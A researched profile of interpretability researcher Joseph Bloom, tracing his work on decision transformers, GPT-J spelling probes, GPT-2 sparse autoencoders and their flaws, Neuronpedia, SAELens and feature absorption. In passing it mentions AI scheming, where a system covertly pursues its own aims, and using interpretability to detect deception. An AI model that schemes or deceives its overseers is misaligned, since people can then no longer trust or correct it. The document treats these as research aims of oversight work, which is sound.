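# Joseph Bloom: from independent interpretability research to the UK AI Security Institute

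## From computational biology to interpreting small game-playing models, 2022–2023

Joseph Bloom is an Australian researcher who studies the internals of neural networks. He heads the Model Transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems. Bloom says the team studies oversight, meaning whether people can monitor and audit AI systems, and whether they can detect or prevent scheming, in which a system covertly pursues its own aims.

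According to *Joseph Bloom*, a profile from the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS), he holds a double degree in computational biology and statistics from the University of Melbourne. In 2022 he left a job at a biology start-up to work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. He spent most of 2023 as an independent researcher, working on small networks that play simple games. Over the winter of 2023–24 he was a scholar at MATS, which pairs new alignment researchers with mentors. His mentor was Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind. Bloom and Johnny Lin then co-founded Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools, and Bloom later joined the UK AI Security Institute.

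### What interpretability researchers look at

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. Training sets its weights, which are numbers that then stay the same from one use to the next. When the network processes an input, it computes further numbers, called activations, which change with the input. Anyone who has the weights can read every activation exactly, but nobody chose these numbers to mean anything, so a list of them explains very little about why the network made a decision.

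Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts compute. Most of this research concerns transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (for a language model, words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, called its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total that each layer reads from and adds to. Within a layer, attention heads move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a score for each possible next token, called a logit, which is higher for more probable tokens.

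Because every part adds to the same running total, researchers can work out how much each one contributed to a score. They can also remove, or ablate, a part by setting its output to zero or replacing it with its average over many inputs, then see which behaviour changes. Researchers call a set of parts that together carry out one behaviour a circuit. Finding circuits is slow. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that many interpretability researchers practise on, has 144 attention heads, and Khadka notes in *MechRL* (2026) that recovering a circuit from them typically takes a purpose-built analysis for each new task. Khadka trained an agent to search for the circuit by ablating heads.

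### Choosing AI over biosecurity

As a student, Bloom worked in a lab that used machine learning to design and study proteins. The lab lost its funding, and he graduated disenchanted with science. He enrolled in a one-year business analytics degree, intending to earn money to give away. A few months before it ended, he took a job at a start-up in proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins. In two years there he did product and science work, wrote Python and R packages, and published a paper benchmarking the company's product.

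In mid-2022 he read Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay on "dying with dignity". Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, argued that humanity would very probably not survive advanced AI and could only try to improve the odds a little. The essay frightened Bloom, who had long respected Yudkowsky and had assumed that cleverer people were dealing with the problem. He also took it as a challenge, because he felt he had not put in the years of effort that might have justified Yudkowsky's pessimism. A few months later he resigned, with a grant from the philanthropic fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX to pay for his retraining. It was a "regrant", meaning that the fund had let an individual decide where the money went.

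The grant left open whether he would work on AI or biosecurity, and his background favoured biosecurity. He spent two to three months deciding, and tracked his time on a project board. He talked to people in both fields, took courses in deep learning and AI safety, and read biosecurity papers. He wrote out how a biological catastrophe might happen, then looked for flaws in his reasoning.

He came to think that biological catastrophes worse than Covid-19 were plausible but that biological extinction was not, because the worse the outbreak, the less likely any given process was to produce it. He found that conversations on the subject tended to go in circles. Extinction required assuming a malicious and very capable group. Because that was a lot to assume, people turned to laboratory accidents, which were easier to believe in, and then had to explain how an accident could kill everyone. For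 AI, he saw no comparable drop in probability as the outcomes got worse. He also had a practical reason to turn to AI. He had believed that only someone like Yudkowsky could contribute to alignment, but he discovered that the field also needed engineers and people to work on governance.

Bloom accepted that someone with a much stronger comparative advantage in biology, or who gives the far future no special weight, could reasonably choose biosecurity, and he said he would be very interested in evidence that he was wrong about extinction. His argument rests on probability estimates that nobody can check against past cases, so someone with different estimates can reject it without finding a flaw in the logic. Marcus Abramovitch, a crypto fund manager who later funded part of Bloom's research, also ranked AI first but was more worried about engineered pandemics than most people in the effective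 altruism movement. He went on to give $24,110 to a project on isolating knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear hazards inside language models, work that belongs to both fields.

After choosing to work on AI, Bloom joined the first round of ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), a course in the technical skills of alignment research. He later led its career development programme. He also became one of two maintainers of TransformerLens, an open-source package Nanda created for examining transformer activations.

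This put him among other newcomers, and by 2023 he thought many of them did too much theory or too much empirical work. In his view, the theorists got little feedback from reality and struggled to win grants. Those who only ran experiments often read little about alignment, so they could not explain why their experiments mattered or choose the next one themselves. He had also seen theorists attempt a single experiment without knowing enough deep learning to do it well. He recommended that researchers learn both to test their own ideas and to justify them, so that they would not have to wait for a partner with the skill they lacked. He credited his start-up years for his own ability to do both, and added that winning funding did not prove his opinions right.

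### The decision transformer

ARENA participants finished with their own project. Paul Colognese, another alignment researcher, suggested the topic of Bloom's project and wrote the first description of it. Bloom did most of the rest, adapting existing code, training the models and building an app that let a person play the game while watching the network's internals. The write-up, Bloom and Colognese's *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, appeared in early 2023.

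Reinforcement learning normally trains an agent by trial and error, but a decision transformer learns from recordings of episodes that other agents have played. It learns to predict the next action, much as a language model predicts the next word. The recordings are labelled with the reward-to-go, which is the reward the recorded agent had yet to receive. After training, a person can set the reward-to-go to any value, high for success or low for failure, and the model acts like an agent heading for that result.

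Bloom liked the design because one small network could imitate agents of very different quality, and a researcher could switch between them by changing a single number. He hoped to learn how a network represents a goal and eventually to edit that goal directly, a plan that the alignment researcher John Wentworth had called "retargeting the search".

In the game, an agent on a grid tries to reach a green goal square while obstacles move about at random. It can go forward, turn left or turn right. Reaching the goal earns a reward of up to 1, and hitting a wall or an obstacle earns −1 and ends the episode. Bloom trained an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent on the game, saved the episodes it produced during training, and trained decision transformers of several sizes on them. The most reliable had one layer and two attention heads, and took only the current time step as input. He also left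 out layer normalisation, a standard rescaling step, so that the contributions of the model's parts would add up simply.

With the reward-to-go set to 0.9, this model avoided walls and obstacles and went to the goal. At 0, it avoided walls, obstacles and the goal. At −1, it still avoided the goal but no longer avoided obstacles. It also kept avoiding walls, which is odd because walking into one would also have earned −1.

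The way the grid is encoded explains much of this. For each square in view, the game supplies one code number for the object on it and another for the object's colour. The network multiplies these by learned weights and adds the results to the residual stream. Bloom measured how much each result raised the score for "forward" relative to "right". For the square directly in front of the agent, the weight was 0.27 on the object number and −0.742 on the colour number.

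| Square ahead | Object number | Colour number | Push towards "forward" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Wall | 2 | 5 | −3.17 |
| Obstacle | 6 | 2 | 0.14 |
| Goal | 8 | 1 | 1.42 |

A wall therefore gives 0.27 × 2 − 0.742 × 5 = −3.17, a strong contribution against moving forward, while the goal square gives +1.42. An obstacle has almost no effect. The reward-to-go doesn't affect this sum, because information about the target can reach the position where the model picks its action only through the attention heads, which come later. This is consistent with the model avoiding walls regardless of the target. The sum is approximate, since other squares in view also had some influence.

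Behaviour that varies with the target has to come from the heads or the MLP after them, and Bloom's ablations confirmed this. Without head 1, the agent walked into obstacles at a target of 0.9. Without head 0, it entered the goal at a target of −1 when it approached from above. When it approached from the left, removing head 0 did not have this effect, but removing the MLP did.

He also explained how head 1 worked. When the square ahead was empty, the head attended to the reward-to-go token, which raised the score for "forward". When something was there, the head attended to the view of the grid instead, and a high object number straight ahead lowered that score. Obstacles have the number 6, so the agent turned away from them, and the MLP amplified the effect.

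Bloom admitted that the code numbers were a mistake. They are arbitrary labels, but the network received them as quantities, so its input for an obstacle (6) was three quarters of its input for a goal (8). Early versions of the model learned to avoid obstacles and avoided the goal as well. He worked around this by showing the model the final steps of episodes more often, and later reported mostly similar results with a better encoding. Still, part of what he had reverse-engineered was a consequence of how he had numbered the squares.

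Readers were surprised by how neatly the ablations separated the behaviours. Bloom told one of them that he had not expected it either, and that he saw no strong reason for it to hold in larger models. The same reader questioned his explanation of why the model was poor at hitting its target when asked for a low positive reward. Bloom had blamed the random obstacles. The reader pointed out that random delays should average out. Bloom conceded that they might with unlimited data, but thought that the recordings held too few such episodes for the model to learn from.

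He was cautious about the result. He had tuned the training to favour a model he could interpret, and the analysis depended on the simplifications. He called its success only weak evidence that the same methods would work on more complicated decision transformers. His methods would also have missed strange behaviour in rare situations, a serious gap for safety purposes.

### MemoryDT

His next model was harder to interpret. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*, from May 2023, Bloom introduced MemoryDT, a decision transformer with three layers, eight attention heads per layer and a memory of nine time steps. It was trained on 24,000 recorded episodes of a different game. In this game, the agent starts beside a key or a ball, then walks down a corridor and finds a key on one side and a ball on the other. To win, it must turn towards the object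 that matches the first one, so the model has to combine the identity of the first object with the layout at the end. Bloom wrote that he did not yet understand the model and took that personally. He described its behaviour at length but did not present a circuit behind it.

Jay Bailey, a former software engineer and MATS scholar, had just joined Bloom with his own funding. After several attempts to find circuits failed, the two studied how the model represented the facts it needed. They published their findings in October as *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* (2023).

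MemoryDT had a separate embedding for each object in each position, so keys on different squares began as unrelated inputs. Bloom and Bailey took the embeddings for the positions where the agent might see its first object, which they called the instruction, and ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which vectors differ most. The main direction separated keys from balls regardless of position. Interpretability researchers call this a feature, a direction in activation space that appears to stand for a concept. The model had no single input meaning "the instruction is a key" and formed this feature in training.

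If that reading was right, it should be possible to fool the model. Bloom and Bailey left the real instruction in place and added two decoys of the opposite kind on other squares, an arrangement that never occurred in the training data. They scored the effect on a scale where 0 meant no change and 1 meant as much change as swapping the real instruction. Most results fell between 0.80 and 0.90, and the best was 0.92. The decoys shifted the feature less than a real swap does, which may explain why the scores fell short of 1. Changing the feature directly, without decoys, produced a very similar pattern. The decoys also worked on a second model trained on the same recordings.

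That is better evidence than the first project had offered, because the analysis led to a prediction that could easily have been wrong. But the theory also implied that each decoy alone should produce about half the joint effect, and in one case one decoy produced 0.43 of it and the other 0.03. Reversing the feature also did not reverse the turn for one layout of the final objects. Bloom and Bailey had found a representation that the model used, but they could not yet explain how the rest of the network used it.

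### Letters inside GPT-J

Bloom next tried the approach on a language model. Matthew Watkins was the main author, and Bloom guided the research through suggestions. They studied spelling, which language models can often do even though they receive tokens rather than letters. Kaushal and Mahowald had shown in 2022 that the embeddings of GPT-J, an open language model, contain information about letters, but they had extracted it with small neural networks, which can find very complex patterns. *Linear encoding of character-level information in GPT-J token embeddings* (Watkins and Bloom, 2023) showed that linear probes were enough. A linear probe looks for a single direction, so the embeddings encode the information in a simple form.

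First letters gave the clearest result. Watkins later summarised it in *Mapping the semantic void*, reporting that with one direction for each letter of the alphabet, the direction closest to a token's embedding matched its first letter 98% of the time. Subtracting a suitable amount of that direction reliably changed GPT-J's answers about the word's spelling. The model then tended to give another letter from the same word, especially one near the front. Bloom concluded that finding a concept inside a model is not enough to predict what will happen when a researcher alters it.

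### Money, mentors and a verdict

Grants paid for all of this. After the FTX money, Bloom received support from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on catastrophic risks. In mid-2023 he raised $51,400 on Manifund, a website where donors and appointed regrantors fund individual projects. Nearly all of it came in two gifts of $25,000, one from the donor Dylan Mavrides and one that Abramovitch directed as a regrantor. Abramovitch cited Bloom's two posts on decision transformers, his work on TransformerLens and ARENA, and his being Nanda's top choice in a shared pool of applicants.

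Abramovitch's one reservation was that Bloom might do better inside an alignment team, with a mentor. Bloom agreed that mentorship was useful and said he would look for some, but he already discussed his work regularly with alignment researchers. At least one respected researcher had told him that he might be learning more alone than he would at an organisation, "but I know Neel disagrees". He thought it plausible that independence was the best arrangement for some people, counting the mentors' time as well as their own. DeepMind, in any case, had recently interviewed him and turned him down. Abramovitch decided that Bloom had earned the right to choose his own direction, although he wrote some months later, when considering a different grant, that independent alignment work without mentorship did not have a fantastic track record.

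Bloom's report to his donors on the Manifund project page, about six months on, partly supports Nanda's side. He wrote that the work had gone more slowly than he expected and that some of his intuitions about how networks store information had been flawed. Neither the MemoryDT post nor the spelling post had attracted much attention, and he did not feel able to claim that they had "moved the needle" much on alignment or interpretability. The project was based on the expectation that language models would be harder to interpret than they turned out to be. If researchers could study language models directly, they had less reason to practise on grid games. A mentor might have spotted this sooner, though the methods that made language models easier to interpret were new in 2023.

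Abramovitch, who funded Bloom and received monthly updates, was happier with the work than Bloom was and scored the grant "10/10". Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* also counts the grant among the programme's successes. It cites the later tools and partnerships and Bloom's post at UK AISI, but doesn't mention the grid games. This suggests that the donors were right to back Bloom, but it gives no reason to revise his modest verdict on the research. By the time he gave that verdict, he was at MATS, with Nanda as his mentor, and had moved to sparse autoencoders, a new method for finding features in language models. Before switching, he asked both large donors whether they minded, and they told him to go ahead.

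## The GPT-2 Small sparse autoencoders, MATS 2023–24

Bloom was in the MATS 5.0 cohort, where Nanda and Arthur Conmy, another interpretability researcher, mentored him. In February 2024 he released twelve sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for GPT-2 small. An SAE is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic and a group from EleutherAI and Lee Sharkey's MATS stream had shown that people could interpret many such directions.

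Bloom's earlier methods could find only what he had thought to look for. In MemoryDT he had compared embeddings that he already expected to differ between keys and balls, and the letter probes for GPT-J needed labelled examples of each letter. SAEs need no labels, and in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024), the post that accompanied the release, Bloom wrote that the method might therefore work even if researchers were wrong about how models think about the world. He also thought it could help with several alignment proposals, including "retargeting the search", the idea behind his decision transformer project, and mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for cases where a model produces an output by an unusual internal route.

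### How a sparse autoencoder works

The residual stream of GPT-2 Small holds 768 numbers for each token, but the model has to represent far more than 768 concepts. Many researchers think models do this by giving concepts overlapping directions, which causes little confusion as long as only a few concepts are present at once. A single number in the stream can then respond to several unrelated concepts. An SAE is an attempt to separate them.

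Let x be the residual stream vector for one token. The encoder subtracts a fixed vector b, multiplies the result by a matrix of learned weights and adds a learned constant for each feature. This gives one number for every feature in the dictionary. A function called ReLU then replaces each negative number with zero:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + c)

The numbers in f are the feature activations, and most of them should be zero. The decoder multiplies each one by that feature's direction, adds up the results and puts b back:

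x̂ = W_dec f + b

The output x̂ is a reconstruction of x. Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a constant λ times the L1 norm of the feature activations, which is their sum. Without this penalty, the SAE could use thousands of features for every token. A feature stays active only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty.

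Researchers want a low L0, which is the average number of features active on a token. Training relies on gradual changes, but a count changes in whole steps, so they penalise the L1 norm of the activations instead. This penalty also shrinks the activations of useful features, which tends to make the reconstruction shorter than the original vector.

A higher λ therefore leaves fewer active features for a person to interpret, but the reconstruction loses more of the information in x. If λ is too high, many features die, meaning they never activate on any input. The ReLU outputs zero for a dead feature, so training has no signal to revive it, and the SAE loses that part of its dictionary. If λ is too low, some features become dense and activate on more than one token in a hundred, or even one in ten. Dense features greatly improve the reconstruction, but people can rarely interpret them.

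Bloom wrote that avoiding both problems had felt like "a bit of an art form". He relied on histograms of how often each feature was active, and wanted most features to be active on between roughly one token in 100,000 and one in 1,000. He also tracked L0, and the cross-entropy loss of GPT-2 Small when the reconstruction replaced the original activations. He regarded these measures as proxies for what he cared about. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which Bloom co-wrote, later said the practical relevance of the usual proxies was unclear.

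### The release

Each of the twelve SAEs reads the residual stream just before one of the model's twelve layers, so the SAE for layer 0 reads only the embeddings. Bloom gave each dictionary 32 times as many features as the stream has dimensions, or 768 × 32 = 24,576. He trained each SAE on 300 million tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, with λ at 0.00008. The intact model has a loss of about 3.3. These are his results for half of the layers:

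| Layer | L0 | Variance explained | Features not dead | Loss with the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.24 | 99.15% | 80.0% | 3.32 |
| 1 | 14.68 | 98.37% | 83.4% | 3.33 |
| 3 | 25.75 | 96.97% | 86.3% | 3.48 |
| 7 | 57.29 | 93.08% | 100% | 3.45 |
| 9 | 71.10 | 92.05% | 100% | 3.45 |
| 11 | 59.16 | 93.30% | 100% | 3.57 |

The SAEs use more features per token (a higher L0) in later layers and still reconstruct the activations less well. Georg Lang suggested to Bloom that the training method might explain the rise in L0. Activations grow from layer to layer. The squared error grows with the square of their size, but the L1 penalty grows only in proportion to it, so the penalty matters less in later layers. A reader later noticed that Bloom's code divided the error by a measure of the activations' size. That would cancel the effect Lang described, so the rise may reflect something about GPT-2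 itself.

Bloom had not yet analysed the dictionaries extensively, but he gave some examples of their features. One feature in layer 2 raised the scores of presidents' first names. One in layer 5 was active on short expressions of thanks or apology, and one in layer 10 on text about violence and conflict. He found these with dashboards, which display the texts on which a feature is most active. He warned that such examples can be very misleading because they leave out the feature's weaker activations. Johnny Lin soon put the SAEs on Neuronpedia, his website for browsing features.

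### Faster training, and a bug

A week before the release, Bloom needed 20 hours to train an SAE with about 50,000 features on a billion tokens. The new ones took three hours each and had similar accuracy and sparsity. He credited the speedup to three changes, two of them based on advice from Anthropic.

The first change was to replace resampling with ghost gradients, a method Anthropic had just described. Bloom had been resampling dead features, which means giving them new weights at intervals, but each time the loss jumped and he had to wait for it to settle. Ghost gradients instead add a term to the loss that trains dead features to fit whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. The second change, which Conmy had found useful, was to start training with a low learning rate and raise it gradually, because this kept features from dying early. The third was to set the starting value of b to the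 geometric median of the activations, a kind of central point, which seemed to prevent dense features.

Within a day of the post going up, someone pointed out an error in Bloom's implementation of ghost gradients. The method takes the exponential of a dead feature's value before the ReLU. That value is negative, so the exponential is small, but it still changes with the encoder's weights, which lets training revive the feature. Bloom's code applied the ReLU first. A dead feature's value is always 0 after the ReLU, so the exponential was always 1 and the encoder's weights received no gradient from it.

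Bloom put a notice at the top of the post, ran ablation experiments and reported that ghost gradients had not been working as intended. The later layers had few dead features simply because he had halved the dictionary size. He had made that change when he thought ghost gradients were working, and it hid the bug. A correct version did reduce the number of dead features, and he planned to add it to his code.

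The correction also changes how to interpret the faster training. If training time is proportional to both the number of features and the number of tokens, using half the features and 30% of the tokens would alone cut it from 20 hours to three. Bloom had shown that a smaller SAE trained on fewer tokens could do about as well by his measures, which was useful to anyone with a small budget. But he had not shown that ghost gradients were the reason or tested the gradual learning rate separately.

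### Was the loss small enough?

Bloom had called his reconstruction scores "pretty good" because the loss stayed below 3.6. A commenter replied that a rise of 0.3 seemed substantial. On the Pile, another large collection of text, that was roughly the difference in loss between the open language models Pythia 410M and Pythia 2.8B, the second about seven times larger. The rise also came from inserting a single SAE, and with one at every layer, the errors might add up or even compound.

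Cross-entropy loss is logarithmic, so small differences can matter more than they seem to. The worst of Bloom's SAEs raised the loss by about 0.27, which cuts the probability the model gives to the correct next token by about a quarter on average. Most of the others raised it by less than 0.2. Another commenter pointed out that the comparison with Pythia is also inexact, because the two model families split text into tokens differently and their losses were measured on different text, but guessed that the comparison was roughly right.

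Bloom accepted the criticism. He had never inserted more than one SAE at a time, though he had once or twice seen errors from early layers spread to later ones. He proposed changing his claim to "pretty good as compared to our previous results", and said it bothered him quite a bit that SAEs did not preserve performance better.

The discussion then turned to whether the loss mattered. One participant argued that an SAE could help explain a narrow task, or monitor a model for lying, without reproducing the model's performance on all text. The critic answered that without good performance on all text, there was little reason to believe the features were the variables the network computes with. Almost any method can reconstruct the activations perfectly on a narrow enough set of inputs. For a single token, a researcher could call the whole activation vector one "feature", but that explanation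 would be worthless for any other input. The critic thought that a network must handle its many tasks with a smaller set of general algorithms. If SAEs missed those algorithms, predictions based on SAEs could fail for the behaviours that matter for safety, such as deception.

Conmy did not see how this applied to most of the field's work. Researchers had explained a circuit in GPT-2 small from a narrow set of sentences, and he said the explanation had held up fairly well elsewhere. It had also helped one of them find inputs that fooled the model. Another commenter questioned whether networks have general algorithms at all, since the abilities of the best models might come from a huge number of crude rules, but added that neither side could prove the point.

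Bushnaq later criticized SAEs in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of notes on interpretability. He estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a language model usually made it perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He also argued that an SAE could miss half or even 90% of a model's features and still raise the loss by only a fraction of a unit.

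The critic had the stronger argument about what SAE features are. A noticeably higher loss shows that the dictionary leaves out something the model uses, and even a low loss would not prove that the features are the model's own variables. SAEs may still be useful for narrow tasks, but researchers have to test each use directly, because they can't predict from a tidy dashboard or a loss of 3.5 whether it will work.

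### The failed replication

Sam Marks, who was also training SAEs, checked Bloom's figures for layers 1 and 7 with his own code. His sparsity measurements roughly agreed with Bloom's, but his losses were higher, at 5.95 against Bloom's 3.33 for layer 1 and 4.29 against 3.45 for layer 7. A loss of 5.95 means the model gives the correct token an average probability of about 0.3%, compared with 3.6% at Bloom's figure. Marks thought the bug was equally likely to be his or Bloom's.

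Bloom responded by running a more thorough evaluation, which supported his original numbers. Marks had also found a mistake in how Bloom calculated the variance explained. Bloom corrected it and got very similar results. He then gave 80% odds that a simple bug explained the remaining gap, and suggested that Marks might be using the wrong activations or a different dataset. Marks had already checked the activations, and when he repeated the test on OpenWebText, the loss at layer 1 was even higher, at 6.45. Bloom next thought that the two programs treated the vector b differently, but Marks showed that they did not, and Bloom conceded that he had been "way too hasty".

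Logan Riggs, another SAE researcher, found the cause. Bloom had trained and tested his SAEs on 128-token passages, a setting also listed on Neuronpedia's page for the layer 0 SAE, *0-RES-JB*. Marks had used passages of any length. When Marks kept to the first 128 tokens, he reproduced Bloom's results.

Both sets of numbers were therefore right, but GPT-2 small can process up to 1,024 tokens, and Bloom's figures covered only a small part of that range. Marks warned that for anyone who used the SAEs on ordinary text, "things will go off the rails pretty quickly". He suggested reporting the loss both for passages of the training length and for longer ones. Bloom was surprised by the effect and said he would train on longer passages.

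The SAEs probably broke down on longer passages because of how GPT-2 encodes position. It learns a separate vector for each position in the text and adds it to the token's embedding, so training on 128-token passages did not include the vectors for later positions. Pythia models encode position inside the attention heads and add no such vector to the residual stream. Marks's SAEs for a small Pythia model, trained on passages of at most 128 tokens, did not break down on longer ones, although his training differed in other ways too.

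Evan Anders and Bloom studied the problem more systematically later that month. Past the 128th token, both the reconstruction error and the number of active features rose steeply, especially in the early layers. The last layers stayed accurate until about the 200th token. Position vectors probably account for most of the failure at layer 0, where the SAE reads only embeddings. They make up a small part of the activations in later layers, so the failure there may have another cause. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* cites this work among attempts to characterise SAE errors.

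### SAEs as DNA sequencing

Bloom, a former computational biologist, compared SAEs to DNA sequencing. Knowing an organism's genome isn't enough to cure all its diseases, but much of modern biology depends on databases that link genes and proteins to conditions such as cancer. Bloom argued that nobody would have discovered some treatments, including certain immune therapies, without this knowledge. He thought some forms of misalignment might likewise be fixable only with a detailed view of a model's internals.

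When the critic raised the loss figures, Bloom applied the comparison with DNA sequencing to his own results. He wrote that if a sequencer gets one or two letters of a gene wrong and a biologist puts that gene into a bacterium, the bacterium will die. He therefore expected that a fairly accurate reconstruction could still do a lot of damage. He had made a similar point in the post, where he said that a biologist who could not put the sequenced DNA back into the organism would not be sure that the sequencer worked. The equivalent test for SAEs is to put the reconstructed activations back into the model, and they only partly passed it.

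How much a small error matters seems to depend on the task. Conmy reported that he and Nanda had studied a circuit with an SAE that used about 50 features per token. Keeping only the ten most active features for each prompt worked better than using an SAE trained to use ten. Another participant looked at an attention head that attended to "Mary" and not to "John" in a sentence. A reconstruction from the three most active features preserved this, but it took more features when "Martha" replaced "John". Weakly active features may be necessary only for fine distinctions. Many one-letter changes to a gene also do no harm, so Bloom's example of the dead bacterium overstates how fragile genes are.

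The comparison is weakest on what counts as a correct reading. Each position in a genome holds one of four known letters, but nobody has an independent list of GPT-2's features. The dictionary an SAE learns depends on its size and on λ, and some of what the model represents may not break down into sparse directions. Bloom himself asked "How would we know?" when he raised this last possibility.

He suggested borrowing another practice from biology, where laboratories sequence the same sample many times. Researchers could train many SAEs on one model and check whether they found similar features. Disagreement would be a clear warning, but agreement would be weaker evidence than it is in sequencing, because every SAE trained with the same penalty could make the same mistake.

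## Decode Research, Neuronpedia and the limits of sparse autoencoders

### From a game to a research platform

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference site for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, and soon turned it into a game. Players read texts that activated a neuron and guessed what it responded to. A language model then used each guess to predict the neuron's activity, and better predictions earned higher scores. Lin (2025) reports in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's.

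When Bloom released his GPT-2 Small SAEs in February 2024, Lin made pages for about the first 3,000 features in each layer and uploaded them without asking. "I hope you don't mind", Lin wrote under Bloom's post. He had labelled the set RES-JB, for "Residuals by Joseph Bloom", because he didn't know how to cite it. The two then put all 294,912 features online together. Lin credits Bloom's direction with turning Neuronpedia from a game that served only one narrow research question into a platform for interpretability researchers.

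In *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, a request for $250,000 on Manifund, Lin wrote that his earlier grants had run out by 9 February and that he was paying Neuronpedia's bills himself. He was also doing all the coding, design and maintenance, and working more than 70 hours a week. The Long-Term Future Fund then funded Neuronpedia for a year.

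According to the launch post of March 2024, *Announcing Neuronpedia*, Lin worked full-time on engineering, design and product, and Bloom helped with high-level direction and product management. The site already had more than 600,000 feature pages, for Bloom's SAEs and for a set that Connor Kissane and Robert Krzyzanowski had trained on attention layers. Visitors could type in their own text to see whether it activated a feature. The post described the labels that GPT-3.5 had written for Bloom's features as "not currently amazing".

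### Decode Research

Bloom and Lin probably founded Decode Research between March and September 2024. Neuronpedia's launch post in March calls Bloom an independent researcher and does not mention Decode, but by September he was using it as his affiliation. Neither Neuronpedia's site nor the funding requests on Manifund give a founding date.

According to Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025), Decode's fiscal sponsor is Ashgro. Ashgro is a US public charity that manages grants, accounts and staffing for AI safety projects, and its charitable status lets those projects take money from almost any source. Neuronpedia's home page lists Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, AISTOF, Anthropic and Manifund among its supporters.

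Decode Research had a small staff. A Manifund request for compute funding, *decode research compute for generating dashboards*, lists only Bloom, Lin and the researcher Curt Tigges. After Tigges left, a funder commenting on Manifund's *support for saelens and other decode research projects* regretted the loss of "the main one with a research background" and welcomed David Chanin, who was getting involved.

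That description of Tigges suggests that Bloom had already left, but the comment has no visible date, and neither Bloom's profiles nor Neuronpedia's blog gives a date for his departure. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) still listed him under Decode in January 2025, as did the SAEBench paper in March. Papers often keep the affiliation an author had when the work was done, so he could have left before either paper appeared.

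### SAELens

Decode's other main product is SAELens, an open-source Python library that grew out of Bloom's training code. *SAELens* (Bloom, Tigges and colleagues, 2024) provides tutorials for the main tasks. To load an SAE, a user picks a published set and a layer, and the library downloads the weights. The user then runs text through the language model and passes that layer's activations through the SAE, which gives the active features for each token. A method called the logit lens shows which next tokens a feature's direction makes more likely.

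To train a new SAE, the user chooses a model, a layer, a text dataset, a dictionary size and a sparsity penalty. Charts track the run, so the user can catch problems such as dead features early. SAELens also works with a companion package that makes feature dashboards like those on Neuronpedia. Users can also train an SAE on artificial data made from directions they have chosen, then check whether the SAE finds those directions. This check is impossible with a real language model, because the right answer isn't known. One of Bloom's projects used SAELens in this way to expose a fault in SAEs.

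### Feature absorption

In 2024 Bloom supervised a team at London AI Safety Research (LASR) Labs, a research programme for people entering the field. The team's paper, *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024), appeared at NeurIPS 2025. Bloom's profile on the MATS site describes him as a LASR mentor and a former MATS scholar.

The team chose the task of identifying a word's first letter because the correct answers are known. They gave Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model, prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and recorded the residual stream at the word "dog". They trained linear probes to read the first letter from these activations. Then they searched Gemma Scope, a large set of SAEs from Google DeepMind, for the feature closest to each probe. They usually found one or a few obvious candidates, but no SAE matched the probes' accuracy.

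One feature in layer 3 seemed to represent "starts with S". Its F1 score was 0.81, where 1 would mean it activated on every S-word and nothing else. But it did not activate on "short", a word the model can spell. A feature for the word "short" activated instead. That feature's cosine similarity to the S probe was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main feature's, but it was about five times as active as the main feature normally is, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. When the team removed the probe's direction from the feature and repeated the ablation, the effect disappeared.

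Chanin and colleagues called this feature absorption. A general feature does not activate on inputs where a more specific feature has taken over its role. A small calculation shows how the sparsity penalty causes this. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for everything else about "short". Both have length 1, and they are at right angles. On the word "short", the SAE has to reconstruct p + c.

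- **Kept apart:** the SAE has one feature for p and one for c. Each has an activation of 1, so the L1 norm is 1 + 1 = 2.
- **Merged:** the SAE has a single feature with the direction (p + c)/√2, which also has length 1. An activation of √2 reconstructs p + c exactly, so the L1 norm is about 1.41.

The reconstruction is perfect with or without merging, but merging cuts the penalty by about 30% and the number of active features from two to one. On other S-words the SAE can still use p alone, so merging has no disadvantage there. The calculation assumes that every feature direction has length 1, a standard constraint that Karvonen and colleagues also include in their description of SAEs. Without it, an SAE could lower the penalty by making its directions longer and its activations smaller.

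The SAE can merge the "short" and "starts with S" directions only because "short" always starts with S. If the "short" direction sometimes occurred without the other, the SAE would have to subtract "starts with S" from the merged direction, which it cannot do because activations cannot be negative. The team confirmed this with artificial data made from four known directions. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one occurred only alongside another, the SAE merged the two and switched off the general feature whenever the specific one was present.

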